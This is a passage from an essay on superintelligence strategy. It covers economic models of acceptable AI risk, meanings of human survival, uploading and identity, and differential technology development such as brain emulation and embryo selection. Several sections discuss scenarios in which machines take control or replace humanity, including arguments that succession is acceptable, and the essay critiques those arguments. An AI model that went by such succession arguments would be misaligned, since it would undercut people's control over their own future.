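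A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, they become less willing to risk their lives for more money. In this example, the AI adds ten points of growth for each point of risk, so society should switch it off when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. With γ = 1, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it happens after only 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, society should never switch it on, even with γ = 1. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

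His second model, like Bostrom's, has a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

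When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to a person's well-being, so it can't justify a large risk. A longer life can justify one, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine extending lives.

Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on deaths. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

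The 91% comes from a choice between using AI now and never using it, so it only appears to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If people can wait for a safer system, later generations can have the longer lives without the 91% risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety is improving. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

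### Whether standing still is safe

Jones's models leave out existential risks from other technologies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. If existing weapons have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that risk stays constant, the chance that they do so within a thousand years is 63%.

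An earlier version of Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) gives two reasons why faster technological progress may reduce the total risk. The first is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage has a risk of 0.2% a year, getting through it in 100 years instead of 200 cuts its total risk from 33% to 18%.

The second is that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, since they have less use for extra goods and a better future to protect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their equation for the yearly risk, which is proportional to *C*^ε × *x*^β. Here *C* is consumption and *x* is the share of output that society doesn't devote to safety. If ε = 1 and β = 10, doubling consumption doubles the risk, but devoting 7% of output to safety brings it back to about its original level. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as society gets richer.

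This argument applies less well to superintelligence. Much of the danger comes from creating it, so reaching that point sooner doesn't reduce the risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, notes that running risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, but doing more of them at once can increase it. If each year's risk rises with the square of the number of experiments that year, ten in one year are ten times as dangerous as one a year for ten years. Faster growth in general could still make humanity safer, even if a faster race to superintelligence did not.

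A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the theory treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. In a race, a developer can keep the profits while everyone shares the danger, so greater wealth need not lead to more safety. Another commenter noted that the graphs in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper cover centuries, while most discussions of AI risk concern the next 20 to 100 years. Society may therefore not have time to become rich enough to protect itself.

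Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. Aschenbrenner also warned in the original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth adds a lot of risk and safety research quickly gets harder.

### Where the disagreement lies

Several of the disputes are about facts. Researchers could learn more about how dangerous a system is, how much safer another year would make it, and whether medicine can defeat ageing without the system's help. The yearly risk from other technologies is also a factual question, though there have been too few catastrophes to estimate it by counting them.

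In a LessWrong debate, one side cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care little about the distant future. The other side cited rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries as evidence that people do care. Surveys could help settle that argument, but not whether governments should follow the majority's wishes.

We can't use evidence to decide whether people who might never exist should count, whether a fifth century of life is worth as much as the first, or who may take the risk of launching a superintelligence. A patient can refuse surgery, but the developer would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still object to the launch because those people hadn't consented.

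These ethical differences don't always change the decision. Suppose that the AI risk is fairly low, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that superintelligence would end both those dangers and ordinary death. The impersonal view and the view that counts only the living would then both favour waiting if another year cut the AI risk by two percentage points, and launching if it cut the risk by only 0.05 points. They disagree only when the cut is between about 0.1 and 0.75 points.

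## What would count as humanity surviving

Bostrom's and Jones's calculations of how long to wait assume that a launch either kills everyone or leaves people alive and better off. Vinge's second question, whether events can be guided so that humanity survives, is harder to pin down, because people can mean at least five things by survival:

- Some humans remain alive.
- Humans live well.
- Humans decide their own future.
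- Humans change into something greater.
- Machine successors carry on human values.

These goals can conflict. A machine guardian that kept everyone safe and comfortable might achieve the first two by giving up the third. OpenAI prioritized the third goal when it asked for limits on superintelligence even if alignment succeeds.

### Existential catastrophe

The weakest test is whether some humans remain alive, which would be met even if the only survivors were a few thousand people in a zoo. Counting survivors would also miss the loss of particular ways of being human. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of research on existential risk, says that people who commit genocide try to remove some of these ways for good, and asks why Bostrom did not build this into his philosophy.

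Researchers therefore usually ask whether humanity has lost its potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three ways this can happen: humans die out, civilisation collapses and never recovers, or civilisation survives but gets locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* compares the two best-known definitions. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

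Neither definition depends on whether the biological species survives. Bostrom writes that it need not be a catastrophe if people change themselves so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Ord includes in "humanity" any new moral agents that people create. So the species could die out without an existential catastrophe, or survive one.

Extinction and loss of control can also happen without each other. An engineered virus could kill everyone while people still controlled all their machines, and a superintelligence could take over every government but keep everyone healthy. A dictator with obedient machines could rule forever, in which case AI would stay under human control but nearly all humans would lose control of their future.

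Such a catastrophe may be hard to recognise when it happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers a totalitarian takeover made possible by AI. If a catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people living just after the takeover can't be sure it was one, because the regime might fall.

She tentatively prefers to define it by the loss of *expected* value. Suppose the regime has an 80% chance of lasting forever, which would destroy 90% of the future's value, and nothing would be lost if it fell. The takeover then immediately reduces the future's expected value by 72%, whatever happens later.

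People can accept either definition and still disagree about particular futures, because they disagree about what is desirable. Greaves notes that some philosophers even doubt that human extinction would be enormously bad, because they count only the interests of particular people, care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or think humans do too much harm to other animals.

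### Vinge's worst and best cases

Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and compared the alternatives to the ways people treat animals. He thought superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or serving as small parts of a larger mind. Some of these lesser minds might only process signals. Others might seem very human but be so devoted to one task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. These lesser minds might be the closest thing to humans left.

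In his best case, humans would become their own successors and remember their origins well enough to temper any injustice. People could live for as long as the universe allows. The successors would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even letting them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. But the unaltered people wouldn't really be in charge, so even in this best case they would live well but decide little.

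What it means to become your own successor depends on the kind of superhumanity. With weak superhumanity, you would only think faster. At a million times human speed, you would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. If your mind merged with another such mind and the result split into three, there might be no answer to which one was you. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that don't change much. But he thought much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost.

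Even a mind that never merged with another would struggle to remain the same person forever. Vinge argues that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely, it must grow, and eventually it may feel little kinship with the person it once was.

Vinge's argument makes more sense as a claim that a mind of fixed size runs out of experiences that are new to it in any important way than as a claim that it repeats itself exactly. A memory of only a thousand bits has about 10^301 possible states, far more than a mind could go through in a few thousand years. That time span is Vinge's guess. A mind could also stay the same size and forget. Someone who remembered only the last two centuries might enjoy the same pleasures forever, but would still lose their early self, by forgetting instead of by growing.

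In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished *connectedness*, the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times, from *continuity*, an overlapping chain of such links. If a growing mind keeps 90% of its links over each century, it has 35% of the original ones after a thousand years and 0.003% after ten thousand, but continuity is preserved throughout.

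That distant mind is your own future if you care about continuity, but more like a remote descendant if you care about connectedness. On the second view, becoming a successor differs only in degree from leaving one behind.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge's best case depends on the strong being kind to the weak. He credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but couldn't find the source, and he left it out of a later version of his essay. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends didn't believe it because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

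People who follow the ordinary Golden Rule can often expect something in return. Even so, the rule had a very limited social scope in the cultures where it began, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*. A superintelligence might have nothing to hope for or fear from humans. It would then have a self-interested reason to be kind only if someone more powerful than itself rewarded kindness.

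Suppose a machine thinks it may one day meet a stronger mind, which will spare it only if it has spared those weaker than itself. Leaving people enough to live on might take a millionth of the machine's resources. If the stronger mind would otherwise take everything, the machine can expect to keep more by sparing people as long as the chance of such a meeting is above one in a million.

But the stronger mind also needs a reason to reward kindness, and that reason would have to come from a still stronger mind. A mind that knows it is the strongest has no such reason, so the minds below it can't count on a reward, and each in turn loses its incentive to be kind. Self-interest can support the rule only if no mind is ever sure that it is the strongest. A machine might still be kind because it cares about people, but its makers would have to give it that concern, and the rule doesn't help them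 do that.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Isolation would mean that humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this, since it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Isolation would last only as long as the stronger group left the weaker one alone.

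In the outcome Chalmers calls inferiority, humans share a world with machines but rank below them. He thinks this may be unworkable, because the machines would be so much faster, and that it would make human lives much less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness most, but he would still much prefer humans to be their peers.

He therefore prefers integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. He thinks that to keep up with machines, people would probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run and *upload*, which means moving their minds into computers. Nobody can do this yet. A machine might scan a preserved brain layer by layer, destroying it in the process, or tiny devices might replace its neurons one at a time. A sufficiently detailed scanner might copy a brain without damaging it.

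### Whether uploads are conscious

Uploading helps people survive only if the uploads are conscious. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious. Others, including Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

Chalmers asks us to imagine a circuit replacing one neuron, then another, until none are left. Each circuit responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves normally and keeps saying that they are conscious. There are three possibilities:

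- Consciousness disappears suddenly, so a single neuron makes all the difference.
- It fades gradually, so at some stage a person with very little experience left sincerely reports that nothing has changed.
- It stays throughout.

He finds the last possibility by far the most plausible. A critic could answer that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind from brain damage insist they can still see. But those patients have damaged brains, whereas everything in Chalmers's example works as it did before.

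The argument also assumes that circuits can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. It applies only to close copies of a brain, so it gives us much less reason to think that a machine with a completely different design would be conscious. This makes machine heirs a riskier bet than uploads.

### Whether an upload is the same person

A conscious upload could still be someone else. Chalmers gives an argument for each side.

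Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. There are then two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, so he should keep Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is only a copy. If so, destroying the original brain can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave, so Dave dies if the scan destroys his brain.

Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, so he seems to survive the whole process. He would presumably also survive if they did the same over hours or seconds, and then it isn't clear why replacing everything at once should kill him.

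The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one must be wrong. Someone who thinks Dave survives can treat the copying as a split. Parfit discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies. He argued that the original person isn't identical to either of the resulting people, but has the psychological relation that matters in survival with each of them. Someone who thinks Dave dies can reply that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement are what preserve him, just as a ship arguably remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one at a time, but not if they build a duplicate from scratch.

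Chalmers isn't sure who is right. He leans towards thinking that people survive even destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He is fairly confident that people survive gradual uploading, especially if they stay conscious throughout. He also takes seriously the view that there is no deep fact about whether someone survives. On that view, people don't survive in the way they imagine even in ordinary life, and uploading may be little worse than waking up in the morning.

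Other philosophers are divided too. A 2009 survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. The 2020 survey also asked about uploading, and about 54% chose death and 27% survival.

An experiment wouldn't settle whether Dave had survived, because the upload would remember being Dave and say that it had survived either way. If everyone used the same destructive method, the answer would be the same for all of them. An operation with a 10% chance of killing each patient leaves about nine in ten people alive, but a 10% chance that destructive uploading is death means a 10% chance that everyone who does it dies.

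### Worthy successors

Some people would be content for humanity to end if its machines carried on. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that such machines would inherit human culture and eventually outgrow their makers, as children do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or shared view that could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could regard their successors as offspring and be proud of them.

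Most of Sutton's argument is about what will happen, and it has the same weak point as Vinge's claim that no ban can last. Even if he is right that succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still try to delay it.

Greaves gives a better reason to accept some successors. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, humans are special because they are highly intelligent and have an unusually large capacity for well-being. It would not necessarily be a catastrophe if other beings with both qualities replaced them. The successors might not even need to be conscious if they created many other beings whose lives went well.

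Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond human limits, may find it odd to fear such a change. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) finds Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat.

The impartial argument leaves out people's attachment to their own kind. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" and that loyalty to other humans needn't be a prejudice like racism. Chalmers similarly writes that self-interest gives people a strong reason to prefer uploading or enhancing themselves, but that the moral argument could go either way if the alternative is an objectively better species.

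How humanity ends also matters. Humanity could fade away without anyone being killed if people freely chose to have fewer children. But machines that killed eight billion people to make room for happier minds would commit an enormous wrong, even if total happiness increased. Sutton and Moravec can accept this, but then they have to explain how people could refuse to be replaced.

Another worry is that machines may not be worthy heirs. There is no test for consciousness, so people might hand the world to machines that talk about joy but feel nothing. The first generation's values might also not last. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing them on intact, the chance that they survive twenty generations is only 36%. The economist Robin Hanson replies that human values also change greatly over time, so people who fear machine descendants are partly afraid of the future itself. He is right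 that human values change, but human descendants inherit bodies, needs and emotions like ours, and machines might not share any of these.

### Four test cases

The disagreements are easier to see in particular futures. Consider these four:

- *A protected reserve.* Machines control the world but leave humans a territory in which to run their own affairs.
- *Universal uploading.* Everyone chooses to move into a computer, and no biological humans remain.
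- *Comfort without a say.* Humans live long, healthy and pleasant lives, but machines make every important decision.
- *Kind machine heirs.* Humans stop having children and die out peacefully, leaving conscious machines that are kind and love art and knowledge.

The table applies the five meanings of survival to each future, along with Ord's definition of existential catastrophe.

| Test | Protected reserve | Universal uploading | Comfort without a say | Kind machine heirs |
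|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some humans remain alive | Yes | Only if uploads count as human | Yes | No |
| Humans live well | Depends on the reserve | Only if uploads are conscious | Yes | No |
| Humans decide their own future | Only on local matters | Yes, if uploads control their computers | No | Only in choosing to die out |
| Humans become something greater | No | Yes, if uploads improve themselves | No | No |
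| Machines carry on human values | Not necessarily | Yes, if uploads count as machines | Partly, since they care for humans | Yes |
| No existential catastrophe | Only if the machines use humanity's potential well | Yes, if uploads are conscious | Only if the machines use humanity's potential well | Yes, if the machines are moral agents and flourish |

None of these futures passes every test without further assumptions. Uploading comes closest, but whether it passes depends on questions about consciousness and identity that nobody has answered. The kind heirs pass Ord's test and fail most of the others. Someone who wants only to prevent an existential catastrophe could therefore accept a future that most people would call the end of humanity.

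People would probably disagree most about a future in which humans live comfortably but have no say in how they are governed. Someone who cares only about well-being might consider it an excellent result, while someone who values self-government would object that humans had become well-kept pets. A gradual loss of human influence could produce this outcome without anyone choosing it.

The futures also differ in how easily people could correct a mistake. Humans who still decide their own future can later choose to upload or to leave the world to machines. If humans have died out, their heirs might recreate the species from stored DNA, but not the people who were lost. Anyone unsure which test is right therefore has a reason to keep living humans in charge for now and put off universal uploading and succession, unless other dangers make waiting too risky.

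## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Humans might stay in charge for longer if a safer way to become more intelligent, or a defence against dangerous machines, arrived before superintelligence. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the strategy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones *differential technological development*.

### Why the order can matter

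Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to enforce a complete ban on a valuable technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. With some bans, a few violations can do little harm. For example, the ozone layer can still recover if a few companies break the rules on chemicals that destroy ozone. But releasing even one tiny robot that copies itself in the wild could be fatal.

People may have more influence over which technology comes first than over whether each one is built. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until people have a defence against it. If the defence arrives ten years after the danger, the total risk is about 18%. If it arrives three years after, the risk is about 6%, and if it arrives before, there is no risk. Both technologies arrive in every case, so changing the order could work even if people eventually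 build everything they can.

It is hard to decide which technologies should come first. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against self-copying robots, whereas advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also recommended pursuing information technology and intelligence augmentation vigorously. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, lists computer hardware among the technologies that are probably bad to accelerate, and isn't sure whether cognitive enhancement is good or bad. His worry about hardware looks better founded today, since faster chips made the current AI race possible.

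Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risk from a technology: make it safer, build defences against it, or develop a substitute that meets the same need. Safer AI designs are an example of the first. Vinge was looking for a substitute, another route to superhuman intelligence that people could take part in.

### What happened to Vinge's projects

Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be much easier than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so engineers can build on the result without fully understanding it. He also pointed to the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution. He listed projects that researchers could start immediately.

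| Vinge's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Computer access away from a desk | Billions of people carry smartphones |
| The internet as a combined human and machine tool | Volunteers used it to write Wikipedia and a great deal of free software |
| Networks that make a team more effective than its members | Shared documents and video calls are routine, but no group mind has appeared |
| Decision aids that users can guide as well as consult | Chatbots work this way |
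| People and computers making art together | Image generators do most of the work from a written description |
| Human-computer teams in chess tournaments | The teams did very well for some years, then engines caught up |
| Electronics inside a developing embryo's brain | In 2025 researchers grew tadpoles with soft electrodes in their brains, to record brain activity |

Engineers delivered most of the items on the list, but this made no one superhuman. Chess is the clearest test of whether a person still adds anything to a strong machine. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter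 more than skill at chess.

Engines have since become far stronger than any person. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may use engines, top games now almost always end in draws. A skilled player may still choose better lines for the engine to examine, but this rarely changes the result. Human-computer teams had a clear advantage only while people and machines had different weaknesses of similar importance.

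Research on other tasks shows a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. People often could not tell when to trust the AI.

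Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform either alone when people were better than AI to begin with. In a bird identification task, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Combinations also did better on creative tasks than on decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested weaker AI than people use now. Better AI helps people more, but it also leaves fewer tasks that people do better than AI.

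A poor interface can waste much of a good model's ability. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important symptoms or didn't follow the model's suggestions. Vinge was right that interfaces deserve serious research, and a better one could have helped a great deal here.

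But these tools can't make amplified humans arrive before AI, because the AI provides most of the amplification. A company that builds a better assistant for scientists is usually also building an AI that is better able to replace them. To change the order, people would need a form of amplification that doesn't depend on frontier models.

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. He feared that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

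He was right that human origins don't guarantee kindness. People do at least know a lot about human motives and have institutions for restraining ambitious individuals. Those institutions depend on nobody being able to outwit everyone else, so they would protect much less against a greatly enhanced person than against an ordinary one.

### Connecting computers to the brain

A direct link between brain and computer might amplify people's abilities more than a screen can. Vinge thought even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke victims. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about 1 megabit a second, ten thousand times as much.

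Implants now help paralysed people speak and control computers, but at much lower speeds. In 2023 researchers in California reported that a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke could produce 78 words a minute through an implant. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so at six characters a word, including the space, this is about 8 bits a second. Neuralink's first patient reached a similar rate when moving a cursor in 2024. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

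By the same arithmetic, ordinary conversation at 150 words a minute carries only 15 bits a second, so a patient could speak normally with far less than Vinge's 100. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people speak, type and play games at around 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. A faster connection won't help much if the brain can't decide any faster what to send.

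Sending information into the brain is harder still. In a trial published in 2025, most participants who completed a year with the PRIMA retinal implant could read letters again after losing their central vision. The implant has 378 pixels and can stimulate the retina thirty times a second. If each pixel is either on or off, the implant sends about 11,000 bits a second, or 1% of Vinge's figure. The implant also restores an existing sense, and Vinge thought adding a new path would be much harder.

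Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives further reasons to doubt that implants will make healthy people superintelligent. *SRG 4*, a reading group guide to the book, summarises them: surgery is risky, the eyes and ears already bring in information very well, and other parts of the brain are probably the bottleneck. People also couldn't simply download each other's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

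### Choosing embryos

Biological enhancement doesn't depend on frontier AI, so it could in principle come first. During IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can test the embryos' genes before implanting one. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considers what would happen if parents chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

The gain depends on how much siblings differ and how many there are to choose from. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that it assumed genetic differences between siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points above the average one. If a predictor's estimates have a correlation *r* with the true genetic differences, the expected gain from *n* embryos is:

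gain = *r* × 7.5 × *E*(*n*)

Here *E*(*n*) is the average highest value, in standard deviations, among *n* random draws from a bell curve. The table uses this formula to compare a perfect predictor with predictors that would give a gain of 6 or 3 points when used to choose among ten embryos.

| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Perfect predictor | Predictor worth 6 points at ten | Predictor worth 3 points at ten |
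|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain in IQ, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Few couples have even ten. Medical Xpress (2019) reported a simulation in which choosing among five embryos gained only 2.5 IQ points.

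Predictors of intelligence are still far from perfect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that using the best predictor of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. But some eggs never develop and some pregnancies fail, so the realistic gain was only 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at about 6 points, less than the 8-point difference that can appear when one person takes a test twice. *How to Make Superbabies* says that a service the company Heliospect has offered would add around 3 to 7 points.

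If average IQ rose by just 6 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 215. But if only one child in ten benefited, the number above 145 would rise by about a quarter. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

A related technique, *iterated embryo selection*, could produce much larger gains. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds would take about five years. If each round gained 11.5 points, the total would be 115. The real gain would be smaller because selection gradually uses up the genetic differences, and nobody knows what such a score would mean for a living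 person.

The main obstacle is making reliable human sperm and eggs from stem cells, which scientists have done in mice but not in people. Children produced after many rounds would also be less closely related to their parents, which could make the method less appealing.

A bigger problem with all these methods is that the children have to grow up. A child conceived this month would be born in September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, when the child would be fifteen months old. Even under Plan A, which delays superintelligence until 2040, the child would be only 12 or 13 when the delay ended.

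If the world waited 25 years for this generation to grow up, about 17% of people now alive would die in that time at the current death rate, and more as the population aged. For someone who counts only people now alive and expects superintelligence to end those deaths, the smarter children would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by up to about 17 percentage points to justify the wait. If superintelligence is fifty years away, or people delay it for other reasons, embryo selection looks much better because it requires no extra wait.

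A commenter on *SRG 4* adapted Good's argument by replacing his ultraintelligent machine with an ultraintelligent person, who could produce even better people. This loop could work, but with 25 years between generations it would repeat only four times in a century. The slow pace might make mistakes easier to correct, but it also means biology would probably lose any open race against machines.

Raising human intelligence might not make AI safer, because some of the smarter people would work on alignment and others on making AI more capable. Vinge's elite could also become hereditary, since wealthy parents would be the first to afford repeated treatment. Medical Xpress adds that the genetic predictors apply mainly to people of European descent.

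### Copying a brain

*Whole brain emulation* would reproduce a particular brain in a computer closely enough for the copy to think and act like the original. Supporters don't have to settle whether the copy is the same person, only whether it has that person's abilities and motives. Emulation requires several steps:

- A machine scans the brain in enough detail to show its neurons and the connections between them.
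- Software traces those connections and works out how each neuron responds to its inputs.
- A computer runs the resulting model and gives it a real or simulated body.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, and about 10^22 if the details of each neuron's electrical behaviour matter. A chip like the H100 can do about 10^15, so the first figure requires about a thousand chips and the second about ten million. There may already be enough computing power for a simple emulation, but scientists don't yet have a human brain scan to run.

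The most complete maps so far are of very small brains. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a simple computer model. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

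In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body that could walk, groom itself and feed. Separate software turned a few of the model's signals into detailed leg movements, so the system is some way from a complete copy of a fly. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what hormones do and how connections change as an animal learns. Nearly forty years after mapping the worm's wiring, scientists still can't simulate all its behaviour.

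A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The fly map came 38 years after the worm map, so the largest complete map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. At that rate, scientists would map a whole human brain in about 2107. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and AI is making it much quicker to trace connections, so the date could be far earlier. But the map would have to arrive many decades before 2107 to be ready by the time advanced AI is currently expected.

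There would be a good case for developing brain emulations first, if that were possible. *Biological superintelligence* proposes such human-like minds as a solution to AI safety. An emulation would start with human values, and researchers could choose to copy someone they trusted. They could also copy a brain without learning how to make a better one, so an emulation is less likely than a self-taught machine to set off an immediate runaway increase in intelligence.

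Emulations could still change the world quickly. A thousand copies of one alignment researcher, each running ten times as fast as a person, could do ten thousand years of work in a year. Copies of an AI engineer could advance AI capabilities just as quickly. A person who was trustworthy in an ordinary job might not stay trustworthy after being copied a thousand times and given enormous influence.

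Through research towards emulation, scientists might also discover how the brain's circuits learn before they can copy anyone's whole brain. Engineers could then use those principles to build a powerful AI with no particular person's values, a danger Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*. As a modest precedent, studies of animal vision helped inspire the neural networks that engineers later used to recognise images.

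Even if emulation succeeded, someone could still build a superintelligent AI later. Suppose, for illustration, that building AI directly has a 20% risk of catastrophe. Successful emulation adds a 5% risk of its own but cuts the later AI risk to 8%, for a total of about 13%. If the emulation project accidentally produces brain-inspired AI instead, the risk is 30%. Pursuing emulation then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of this accident is below about 43%.

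Present-day AI weakens this objection somewhat. Developers have made a lot of progress without a detailed understanding of the brain, so brain research may no longer speed them up much. But that progress is also the main reason to doubt that emulation can come first.

### Building defences first

Defensive technologies can be developed without creating a superior mind, and many already exist. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed concentrating on them in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called the approach *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic.

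His argument is partly political. Switzerland's mountains made it harder to invade and helped its people govern themselves. If technology makes attacks harder everywhere, people can be safe without giving one authority the power to watch and control everyone. Defensive technology would therefore be a way out of Bostrom's vulnerable world without the surveillance Bostrom considered.

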